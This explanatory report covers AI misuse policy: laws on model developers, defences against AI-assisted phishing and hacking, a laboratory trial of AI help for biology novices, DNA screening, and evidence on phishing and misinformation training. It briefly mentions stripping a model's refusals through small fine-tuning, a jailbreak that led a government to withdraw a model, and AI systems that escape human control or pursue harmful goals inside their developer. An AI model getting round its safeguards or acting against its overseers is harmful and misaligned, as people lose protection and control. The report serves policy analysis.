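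Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to cooperate out of self-interest to stop the spread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials, because neither country wanted terrorists to have them. The same reasoning could support a narrow agreement on models that help create pathogens, since an epidemic might reach both countries. The reasoning is weaker for hacking, because each government may hope that the other suffers more.

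### What the law asks of developers

Laws already in force are much less ambitious than nonproliferation. They mostly require developers to examine their models, reduce serious risks and report what goes wrong.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk" | Document the model; for systemic risk, also test it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure it | Exempt from some documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk |
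| EU code of practice (2025) | Developers who choose to sign | Define acceptable risk and release a model only if it meets that standard | Duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | No general exemption; the framework must cover the security of unreleased weights |

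The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such thresholds are easy to check, but they measure the computation used in training, not the harm a model can do. As training becomes more efficient, developers need fewer operations to produce the same dangerous ability, and could eventually produce it in a model below the threshold. The European Commission can partly address this problem by designating models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

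Gomes identifies another gap, which is that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing used for the original training. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and someone removes its refusals by training it on another million. If each token takes the same amount of computing, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, and the modification uses one five-millionth of that. Someone doing this for criminal purposes would be unlikely to register with a regulator anyway, but the gap matters for companies that distribute altered models openly. Other rules, including those on product liability, may still apply to them.

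SB 53 relies mainly on transparency. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own published rules. The law doesn't set a minimum safety standard for models.

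An American law requiring a licence to publish model weights might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

None of these laws requires a guarantee. The EU requires developers to mitigate risk, and signatories of its code promise to keep the risk acceptable, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic promise voluntarily. The June order came closer to requiring a guarantee, because the government withdrew a model over a single narrow jailbreak. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. The government later lifted the order, even though Anthropic's new filter does not block the technique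 every time.

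## What can society do to withstand misuse?

Laws and safeguards reduce misuse without ending it, so some attackers will get help from a capable model. How much harm they do then depends on defenses outside the model, from a company's spam filter to a country's stock of vaccines. Bernardi and colleagues call strengthening such defenses "adaptation", which they define as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and how widely they have spread. A spam filter fits this definition because it works the same way whether a criminal wrote the email with a jailbroken hosted model, with a downloaded one or by hand.

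*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares AI with the car. Although the number of vehicles kept growing, road deaths began to fall around 1970 thanks to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. The comparison is encouraging, but seat belts and airbags are changes to the product rather than to society. The history therefore supports combining safer products with a better prepared society, but it provides little evidence of what either would have achieved alone.

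### From a phishing email to its damage

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptations by where they interrupt the path from a harmful use of AI to its final impact. Their running example is spear phishing, or phishing tailored to a particular person. In it, a criminal uses a model to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, steals confidential files and sells them to a hostile government.

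| Kind of measure | What it does | Examples for spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or less attractive | Keep staff names and contact details private, prosecute offenders |
| Defence | Makes the use less likely to succeed | Filter and flag suspicious emails, let very few people open sensitive files |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after a success | Plant false documents among the real ones, compensate victims |

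Some invented figures show how the measures combine. A criminal plans to send 10,000 emails, 4% of readers would give away their password, and each theft of files costs $100,000. With no protection, the criminal would succeed 400 times and do $40 million of damage. Keeping contact details private halves the number of emails to 5,000. Filters stop 90% of those, so 500 arrive and 20 readers give away a password. Only one account in ten gives access to sensitive files, which leaves two thefts, and false documents halve the loss from each, so the total damage is $100,000. If a better model made the emails twice as persuasive, the damage would double to $200,000, which is 0.5% of $40 million. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since an email good enough to get past the filter is also more likely to fool its reader.

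There is some evidence that such defences work, and that attackers adapt to them. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that email phishing fell to 6% of the intrusions investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and attributes the fall to better automated controls. Attackers turned to the telephone instead, and voice phishing rose to 11%. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 breaches from many contributors, found that phishing held steady at 16%, so the decline may not extend beyond the kind of organisation that hires Mandiant. Verizon also found that, in simulated attacks, the typical success rate of calls and text messages was 40% higher than that of emails.

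Because attackers change their methods, Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. People identify and assess a risk, find and compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. They use the results in the next assessment. In voice phishing, for example, investigators have already found that callers persuade IT help desks to let them bypass multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. A company could respond by requiring the help desk to call employees back on a number it already has. It would compare the cost and inconvenience of this rule with those of other options, try the rule in one department, and count how many test calls still succeed.

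Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it is good at going through this cycle. That takes more than knowing about a risk, and they point out that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They offer the framework as an aid to brainstorming and don't claim that any particular measure is worth adopting, so each one needs its own evidence.

The same framework applies to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem more efficient. Governments could limit automation in high-stakes fields, require a person to approve certain decisions, and remove AI systems that make bad ones. These measures are less dependable than those against phishing, because the threat of prison that may deter a criminal does not deter a model, and because removing a harmful system requires that people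 can still recognise the harm and overrule the system.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Many attackers can exploit a flaw in the victim's software without having to deceive anyone. In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches started with such a flaw, more than with any other cause, while the share that started with stolen passwords or other credentials fell to 13%.

One measure of attackers' speed is the average time from the release of a patch, an update that repairs a flaw, to the first attack that uses the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this time fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. The 2025 estimate means that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch was available.

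Quick patching is still worthwhile. The average covers only flaws that someone exploited, and a few attacks that began months before a patch can lower it a lot. Most victims also aren't hit by the first attacker. In 2025, at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches came out, and three more did afterwards. An organisation that installed the patches at once would have been safe from those later attacks.

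Defenders, meanwhile, have become slower. Verizon looked at flaws in a US government catalogue of those that attackers are known to use:

| | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of these flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

The typical organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix. One that fixed 38 out of 100 the year before would have fixed 39 out of 150 in 2025. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that organisations did about as much repair work as before while the number of flaws grew. Verizon gives a similar explanation, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), that there are often too many flaws and not enough time.

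AI was not the main cause of these breaches. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and technical failures. Criminals did use AI to write malicious software, but according to Verizon less than 2.5% of it used uncommon techniques. Defences against well-known attacks were therefore also right for most attacks that involved AI. Verizon's data end in November 2025, before the large jumps in AI hacking ability of 2026, and this may no longer hold for models that can build a complete attack by themselves.

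Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but Project Glasswing showed that repairs lag behind. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to totals that Openwall (2026), a project that distributes security software and news, copied from Anthropic's public dashboard. By 2 November, the dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 known patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share repaired had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number awaiting repair had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At the rate they patched flaws over those five months, maintainers would need nearly four more years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

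These totals are approximate. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found in September that the dashboard counted 421 repairs while Anthropic's detailed record listed 202. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws critical or high in severity, while the software's maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same flaws such a rating. When a warning is overstated, volunteers spend time on it that they could have spent on a more dangerous flaw. Paying people who can check reports and write and test repairs would therefore probably do more good at present than another search for flaws.

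Defenders cannot fix every flaw, so they also need to know which to fix first. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose training AI agents to attack copies of real systems, to learn which flaws a real attacker would be likely to use. They would confine these agents to closed, audited test networks and pass on only the findings, through separate agents built for defence. The plan suits defenders who are short of repair time, but it creates another set of powerful hacking tools that someone could steal. It therefore depends on some of the controls that Zhuo and colleagues criticise as weak.

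Developers usually wait before publishing the details of a flaw, to give users time to update. Anthropic follows the industry convention of waiting 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. The median time for the repairs that organisations complete is 43 days, so a 45-day wait covers only about half of them. The wait also protects users less than it used to, because a model can sometimes identify the flaw from the patch, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

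### Clinics, schools and water companies

Small organisations used to have some protection because they were poor targets. Zhuo and colleagues explain that skilled attacks took so much labour that criminals saved them for valuable victims and used crude, automated attacks on everyone else. An AI agent can tailor attacks to thousands of victims at little extra cost, and it doesn't matter to the criminal if most of the attacks fail.

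Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Verizon found that about 31% of victims paid and that the median payment was $139,875, so a successful attack brings in very roughly $43,000. If an attempt takes $2,000 worth of a skilled person's time, about one in 22 attempts must succeed to break even. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $50, one in 870 is enough. Both costs are invented, and the calculation leaves out the expense of collecting and laundering the money, but it shows why an old program in a small clinic, which no expert would have bothered to study, may now be worth attacking.

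Different organisations need different help. In schools and universities, 34% of the breaches in Verizon's data began with an exploited flaw and 22% with phishing. In healthcare the shares were 20% and 14%, and staff mistakes, such as misconfigured systems, were also a persistent cause. A school might gain most from someone who installs its updates, while a hospital also needs systems that make mistakes less likely.

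Suppliers can do much of this work for their customers through secure defaults, meaning settings that are safe unless someone deliberately changes them. Without such defaults, security gaps can persist. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party service providers had fully corrected missing or badly set up multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. If cloud providers required multifactor authentication from the start, customers would not have to discover that it was missing. One decision by a large supplier can protect thousands of customers that have no security staff, as automatic updates already protect browser users.

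Some attacks will succeed anyway, so organisations also need to be able to recover. Most ransomware victims in Verizon's data managed without paying, and the median payment fell slightly from the year before. But Kutscher reports that criminals now destroy backups so that victims must either pay or rebuild everything. Mandiant advises keeping backups separate from the main network's accounts, in a form that nobody can alter. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend backup power for hospitals and regular drills for restarting a power grid. These preparations also help after a fire or a storm, which makes them easier to justify to a small utility that doubts anyone will attack it.

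### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

Biological attacks are much rarer than computer break-ins, so there are no yearly figures on how they succeed. Researchers can instead test how much AI helps with the necessary skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the outer safety filters switched off.

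For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They first measured small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind that researchers use in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

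Only 4 of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, but this difference fell just short of significance. The AI group tended to get further through the steps of each task before stopping. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

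The trial was too small to rule out a considerable effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

The laboratory study also shows that much of the difficulty lay outside the model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a movement that text only describes. The models also made mistakes that novices could not spot, such as proposing wrong DNA sequences. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were more than four times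 as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Those tasks don't require steady hands or the ability to recognize healthy cells.

A real attacker would face further obstacles. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to hide their work. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a complete project.

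The result is less reassuring about the present. The models dated from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so people with more practice might get much more out of the same model. The trial did not include trained biologists, whom a model might help in other ways, or laboratory robots, which could replace some of the manual skill. Hong and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate the worst case.

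Even much greater help with laboratory skills might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is only informed opinion, and forecasts in this field have a mixed record, since experts and forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group in an earlier trial would finish the core tasks. But the estimate makes sense if obstacles such as obtaining materials remain, and governments can make those obstacles larger.

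### Screening, surveillance and cleaner air

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can screen each order by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and by checking who the customer is. In the United States this was voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a binding policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding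 for up to five years.

The rules take full effect only in October 2027, and private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen orders. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on an article in *Science*, gives the views of several American experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder, but worries that someone could spread small orders across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, other ways of altering DNA, or other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about other countries, because Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar efforts under way and foreign suppliers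 may adopt American rules to keep their American customers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds this work, would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, someone who chose a supplier at random would face roughly a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of detection. Someone who knew which suppliers don't screen would face almost no chance of detection, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find.

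Repeated attempts work differently here than against a chatbot. A person who places five orders with suppliers chosen blindly has a good chance that at least one goes through. But if the outcomes are independent, the chance that none of the five is flagged is only about 0.2% (0.28⁵). Under the American policy, a flagged order is reported to authorities such as the FBI, so each attempt is also a chance to get caught.

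If a dangerous pathogen spreads despite these controls, public health agencies can try to detect it early by looking for unusual patterns in hospital visits or testing sewage for genetic material. When infections double every three days, an agency that notices two weeks earlier faces about one twenty-fifth as many cases. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses COVID-19 as a test case to diagnose the failures of existing monitoring systems. It also treats attribution, or finding out who released a pathogen, as a deterrent, which makes attribution a form of avoidance.

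Cleaner indoor air would work against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified yet. If infected people release *E* particles an hour into a well-mixed room of volume *V*, and ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light clean the whole volume *k* times an hour, the concentration settles at

$$\frac{E}{kV}.$$

Raising *k* from 2 to 6 therefore cuts the concentration to a third. Suppose each patient infects two others, and 60% of infections come from shared indoor air and fall in proportion to the concentration. Cleaning all indoor air this well would lower the number of people each patient infects from 2 to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The outbreak would still grow, but after ten rounds of infection one case would lead to about 6 new ones instead of 1,024, which would give doctors and vaccine makers much more time. Cleaner air does little against diseases that spread by touch or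 at very close range, and refitting a country's buildings would take years.

Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation. Both also help against natural pandemics, so they would be useful even if nobody misused AI to make a pathogen.

### Who pays for resilience

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, added societal resilience to the three areas of AI safety research in the 2025 version, which were assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. Its reason was that a growing number of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new area covers monitoring how AI spreads, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways to trace their actions. It sets no policy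 or budget, however.

Governments, charities and AI companies pay for some of this work. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded a competition to build AI that protects critical infrastructure. Britain's ARIA has turned its Safeguarded AI programme towards resilience. Sentinel Bio supports DNA screening. It and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, helped pay for Hong and colleagues' trial.

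The sums appear small next to spending on AI itself. The Singapore Consensus forecasts that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the yearly output of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which means roughly $500 billion or more. The £18 million that ARIA moved into tools for modelling and proof is about 0.005% of that. The comparison is partly unfair because it sets a single British programme against worldwide investment. Hospitals, companies and governments also spend a great deal on security and public health without calling it AI resilience. Spending is better tracked in climate policy, where Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of finance goes to adaptation. There seems to be no such figure for AI.

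The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has to write the DNA screening standards, approve the screening programs and test suppliers, but NTI points out that these duties are "subject to the availability of funding". 王 quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who doubts that the money will arrive in time.

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor called for resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. They attribute underinvestment in resilience to the number of institutions that have to act together to build it. A developer, by contrast, can add a filter on its own.

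The DNA trade supports this explanation. A supplier that screens carefully bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit and careless competitors can charge less. Large American DNA companies have endorsed a law that would cover the whole US market, which suggests that they would accept the cost if their competitors had to bear it too. Open-source software has the same problem of shared benefits. A $50,000 repair that saves each of 10,000 users $100 is worth $1 million in total, but no single user has a reason to pay for it.

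But coordination can't be the whole explanation. A company can turn on multifactor authentication or separate its backups without anyone's agreement, and it benefits even if no one else does the same. Many companies still haven't taken these steps, which points to a lack of staff, time or attention. Control also needs coordination, arguably more than defence does, because a single developer can undo the restraint of all the others by publishing a dangerous model, whereas a hospital's good backups remain useful whatever other hospitals do.

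A further difficulty is that defenders may be slow to adopt new tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will affect the economy gradually because organisations take up new technology only as fast as they can change how they work. Electric power did little to raise factories' productivity for almost 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings around it. A hospital likewise has to train staff, replace equipment and get its budget approved before a better defensive model protects any patients, while a small criminal group can change its methods in an afternoon.

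## How much protection does education give?

Training a hospital's staff can prevent only harms that depend on a decision by one of them. A thief who asks for a password by email needs someone to provide it. A fake video of a politician does damage only if people believe it, and a chatbot's wrong medical advice does damage only if someone follows it. Better-informed people could prevent many such harms, along with careless uses such as pasting patients' records into a public chatbot. But an attacker can break into a power grid through an unrepaired flaw without fooling anyone. In Verizon's data, about twice as many breaches began with such flaws as with phishing, so most breaches would still happen even if no employee ever fell for a phishing email. A pathogen spreads regardless of what people know about AI, and public education can do little about an AI system that pursues harmful goals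 inside the company that built it.

This leaves a fairly narrow claim to test, which is that teaching people about deception makes them harder to deceive, by enough and for long enough to justify the effort. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on phishing.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. Over eight months in 2023, the provider sent 19,789 employees about one simulated phishing email a month. Most of those who clicked the link landed on a training page. The training was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either generic or adapted to the email they had received. A control group saw an error message instead.

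Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, from roughly 14% to 12%. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Training made almost no difference for the vacation message. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital also requires a yearly security course, and employees who had just taken it failed as often as those who were overdue.

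How much 1.7 points is worth depends on what the attacker needs. If every click does its own separate damage, training prevents about an eighth of it, which might well justify a cheap course. But often one password is enough. Suppose a criminal writes to all ten people in a small office, and each clicks independently with a probability of 14% without training or 12% with it. The chance that at least one of them clicks is

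$$1 - 0.86^{10} \approx 78\% \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 72\%.$$

In an office of 50 it is over 99% either way.

One reason for the small effect is that few employees took the lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. In any month, most of the staff hadn't clicked and so learned nothing. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who abandoned one. Ho and colleagues think this is partly a real benefit of the exercise, because finishing a plain text page brought no such improvement. That is some evidence for a benefit, but an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish, so the people who finish one may already be more careful.

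Other large studies are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month trial at a company where half of the participants saw a training page after clicking a phishing link. In that half, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the half that saw no page. Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found that training helps a little, but as a periodic reminder that phishing exists rather than through its content, which employees rarely read. Lain and Jost describe phishing as a problem of attention rather than knowledge, even for the people who fall for it most, and conclude that forcing employees through the material doesn't help.

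Training might even embolden people. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated phishing campaigns in which everyone who clicked saw a lesson. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because nothing bad had happened. The data can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. However, lessons that explained how an email plays on emotions, or that urged people to report suspicious messages, seemed to largely remove this increase.

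All these studies used emails that people wrote for many recipients at once, whereas AI makes it easy to tailor emails to individuals. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a project shared with a colleague. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the first level to the fourth. An email that fooled 10% of readers at the first level would therefore fool about 19% at the fourth, a rise five times as large as the reduction from training in San Diego. The participants knew they were in a study and only said what they would do, so the real rise could be quite different.

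### More accurate, or only more suspicious?

An employee could avoid every phishing email by never opening any email. Similarly, someone could reject every false news item by disbelieving all news. Many early studies of false news missed this problem because they measured only how much people believed false items.

Suppose someone judges ten true headlines and ten false ones before and after a course:

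| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines believed | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False headlines believed | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct judgements | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The person now believes half as many false headlines but also rejects two more true ones, so they are right as often as before. Outside the laboratory the result would be worse, because most news people see is true. With 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, the same person would have made 78 correct judgements before the course and 62 after it.

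Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, separates the ability to tell true from false from the general readiness to believe. Let *H* be the share of true items a person believes and *F* the share of false ones. The ability, called discrimination, is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where *z* turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Before the course, discrimination is *z*(0.8) − *z*(0.4), or 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. Afterwards it is *z*(0.6) − *z*(0.2), or 0.25 + 0.84, which is 1.09 again. The course has moved the point at which the person says "true" and taught nothing about which headlines are true.

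People may not need to be more suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants already rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and they were better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones. A course that only makes such people more doubtful worsens their tendency to reject true news.

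### Ninety-second videos and a game about fake news

Some psychologists hope to prepare people for manipulation the way a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. They call this inoculation. In a lesson, they warn people that someone may try to mislead them, show them a harmless example of a trick, and explain why it is misleading.

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds, each covering one trick, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options. In six randomised studies with more than 6,000 Americans, participants watched one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated invented social media posts. In the first five studies, the videos improved recognition of the trick by between 0.28 and 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 means the average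 person who saw the video did better than about 69% of those who didn't. The effect on what people said they would share was smaller, between 0.10 and 0.22.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some of the viewers got a single question asking which trick a headline used. They answered correctly more often than a comparison group, but the difference was at most about 4.5 percentage points, just short of the minimum that the researchers had declared worthwhile in advance. That is still a respectable effect for a 90-second advertisement that can reach millions of people. However, the question told viewers to look for a trick, and people don't get that prompt in ordinary life. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) examined whether the skill carries over to scrolling through a feed, and they put their conclusion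 in the title, *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*.

The evidence is weaker for *Bad News*, a browser game played by more than a million people, in which players spread misinformation to learn how it works. *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023) re-analysed earlier experiments and found that *Bad News* and a similar game made players call all news false more often, without making them better at telling true news from false. One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, where this ability rose by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone in it saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the second may have been easier to judge. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) had 150 Indian participants play the game and gave half of them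 the two sets in reverse order. The improvement disappeared, though the study was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

Attempts to pool the evidence contradict each other. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both videos and games help people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall. Two of these researchers also worked on the YouTube study. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media-literacy training did not improve this ability but did lead people to judge more items false. The two analyses pooled different sets of experiments, which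 may explain some of the conflict. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, regards the analysis by Simchon and colleagues as a direct rebuttal to an earlier, critical one based on only eight studies. The videos probably do teach people something, but it is much harder to argue that the game does.

The second analysis also found that paying people for correct answers improved their discrimination without making them more suspicious. Since payment doesn't teach people anything, they must already have had some ability that they weren't using. This result fits well with Lain and Jost's description of phishing as a problem of attention.

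### Tips that fade and courses that last

Media-literacy teaching covers broader skills, such as checking who published a claim and comparing several sources. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024) pooled 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and found an average benefit of 0.60 standard deviations. The benefit was smaller for reducing belief in misinformation (0.27) than for telling true information from false (0.76). Courses with several sessions worked better than single lessons, and college students gained more than adults recruited online.

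The short versions that platforms and governments can spread cheaply look much less impressive. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, literacy tips and news reports about misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, nearly all of these reduced belief in both false and true claims. In the United States, where the researchers asked again a week later, every effect had disappeared. Too much doubt could be harmful in medicine, for example. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that a lesson on health news made American adults more suspicious of accurate reports about cancer, although a general lesson on news did not.

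The best evidence for education comes from a classroom trial in Bihar, India, with 13,500 students from 583 villages. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues describe how they worked with a state agency to teach a four-month course on health misinformation. Students who took it became significantly better at telling true from false information and relied less on unreliable sources. The benefit was still there four months after the course ended. It had also spread to political claims, which the course hadn't covered, and to the students' parents.

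The results probably differ mainly because the Bihar students had months of practice, whereas Hoes and colleagues' participants read a few tips and San Diego's employees looked at a page for ten seconds. The Bihar course also aimed to change what the students considered normal behaviour, which a web page can hardly do. But Amar and colleagues measured judgements and stated preferences about information, and nobody knows yet whether such a course would stop a student from sending money to a fraudster ten years later.

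### Learning to spot an AI-generated face

Untrained people are poor at recognising AI-generated material. A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, covering 56 studies, found average accuracy of 62% for voices, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, where guessing would give 50%. Research on training people to recognise such material has concentrated on images.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, trained 524 people with short videos and practice questions about telltale flaws, such as mismatched earrings or skin without pores. Each participant saw faces from only one of five image generators. Some got general training and others got training on the flaws of that particular generator. The figures below show how often participants correctly judged a single image as real or fake:

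| Generator | General training: before → after | Specific training: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

Faces from the newest generators weren't the hardest to recognise, because they often looked too perfect. The 342 people who returned for a test five months later did not do significantly worse. This effect lasted much longer than most studies of misinformation have found.

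In practice, people seldom know which generator a fraudster used, and general training didn't help them judge GPT-5's images and made them worse at judging Stable Diffusion's. The fakes in the experiment came straight from the generators, whereas a fraudster can make fifty and keep the most convincing. Developers also remove telltale flaws in new versions, so a skill can go out of date even if people remember it. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the test.

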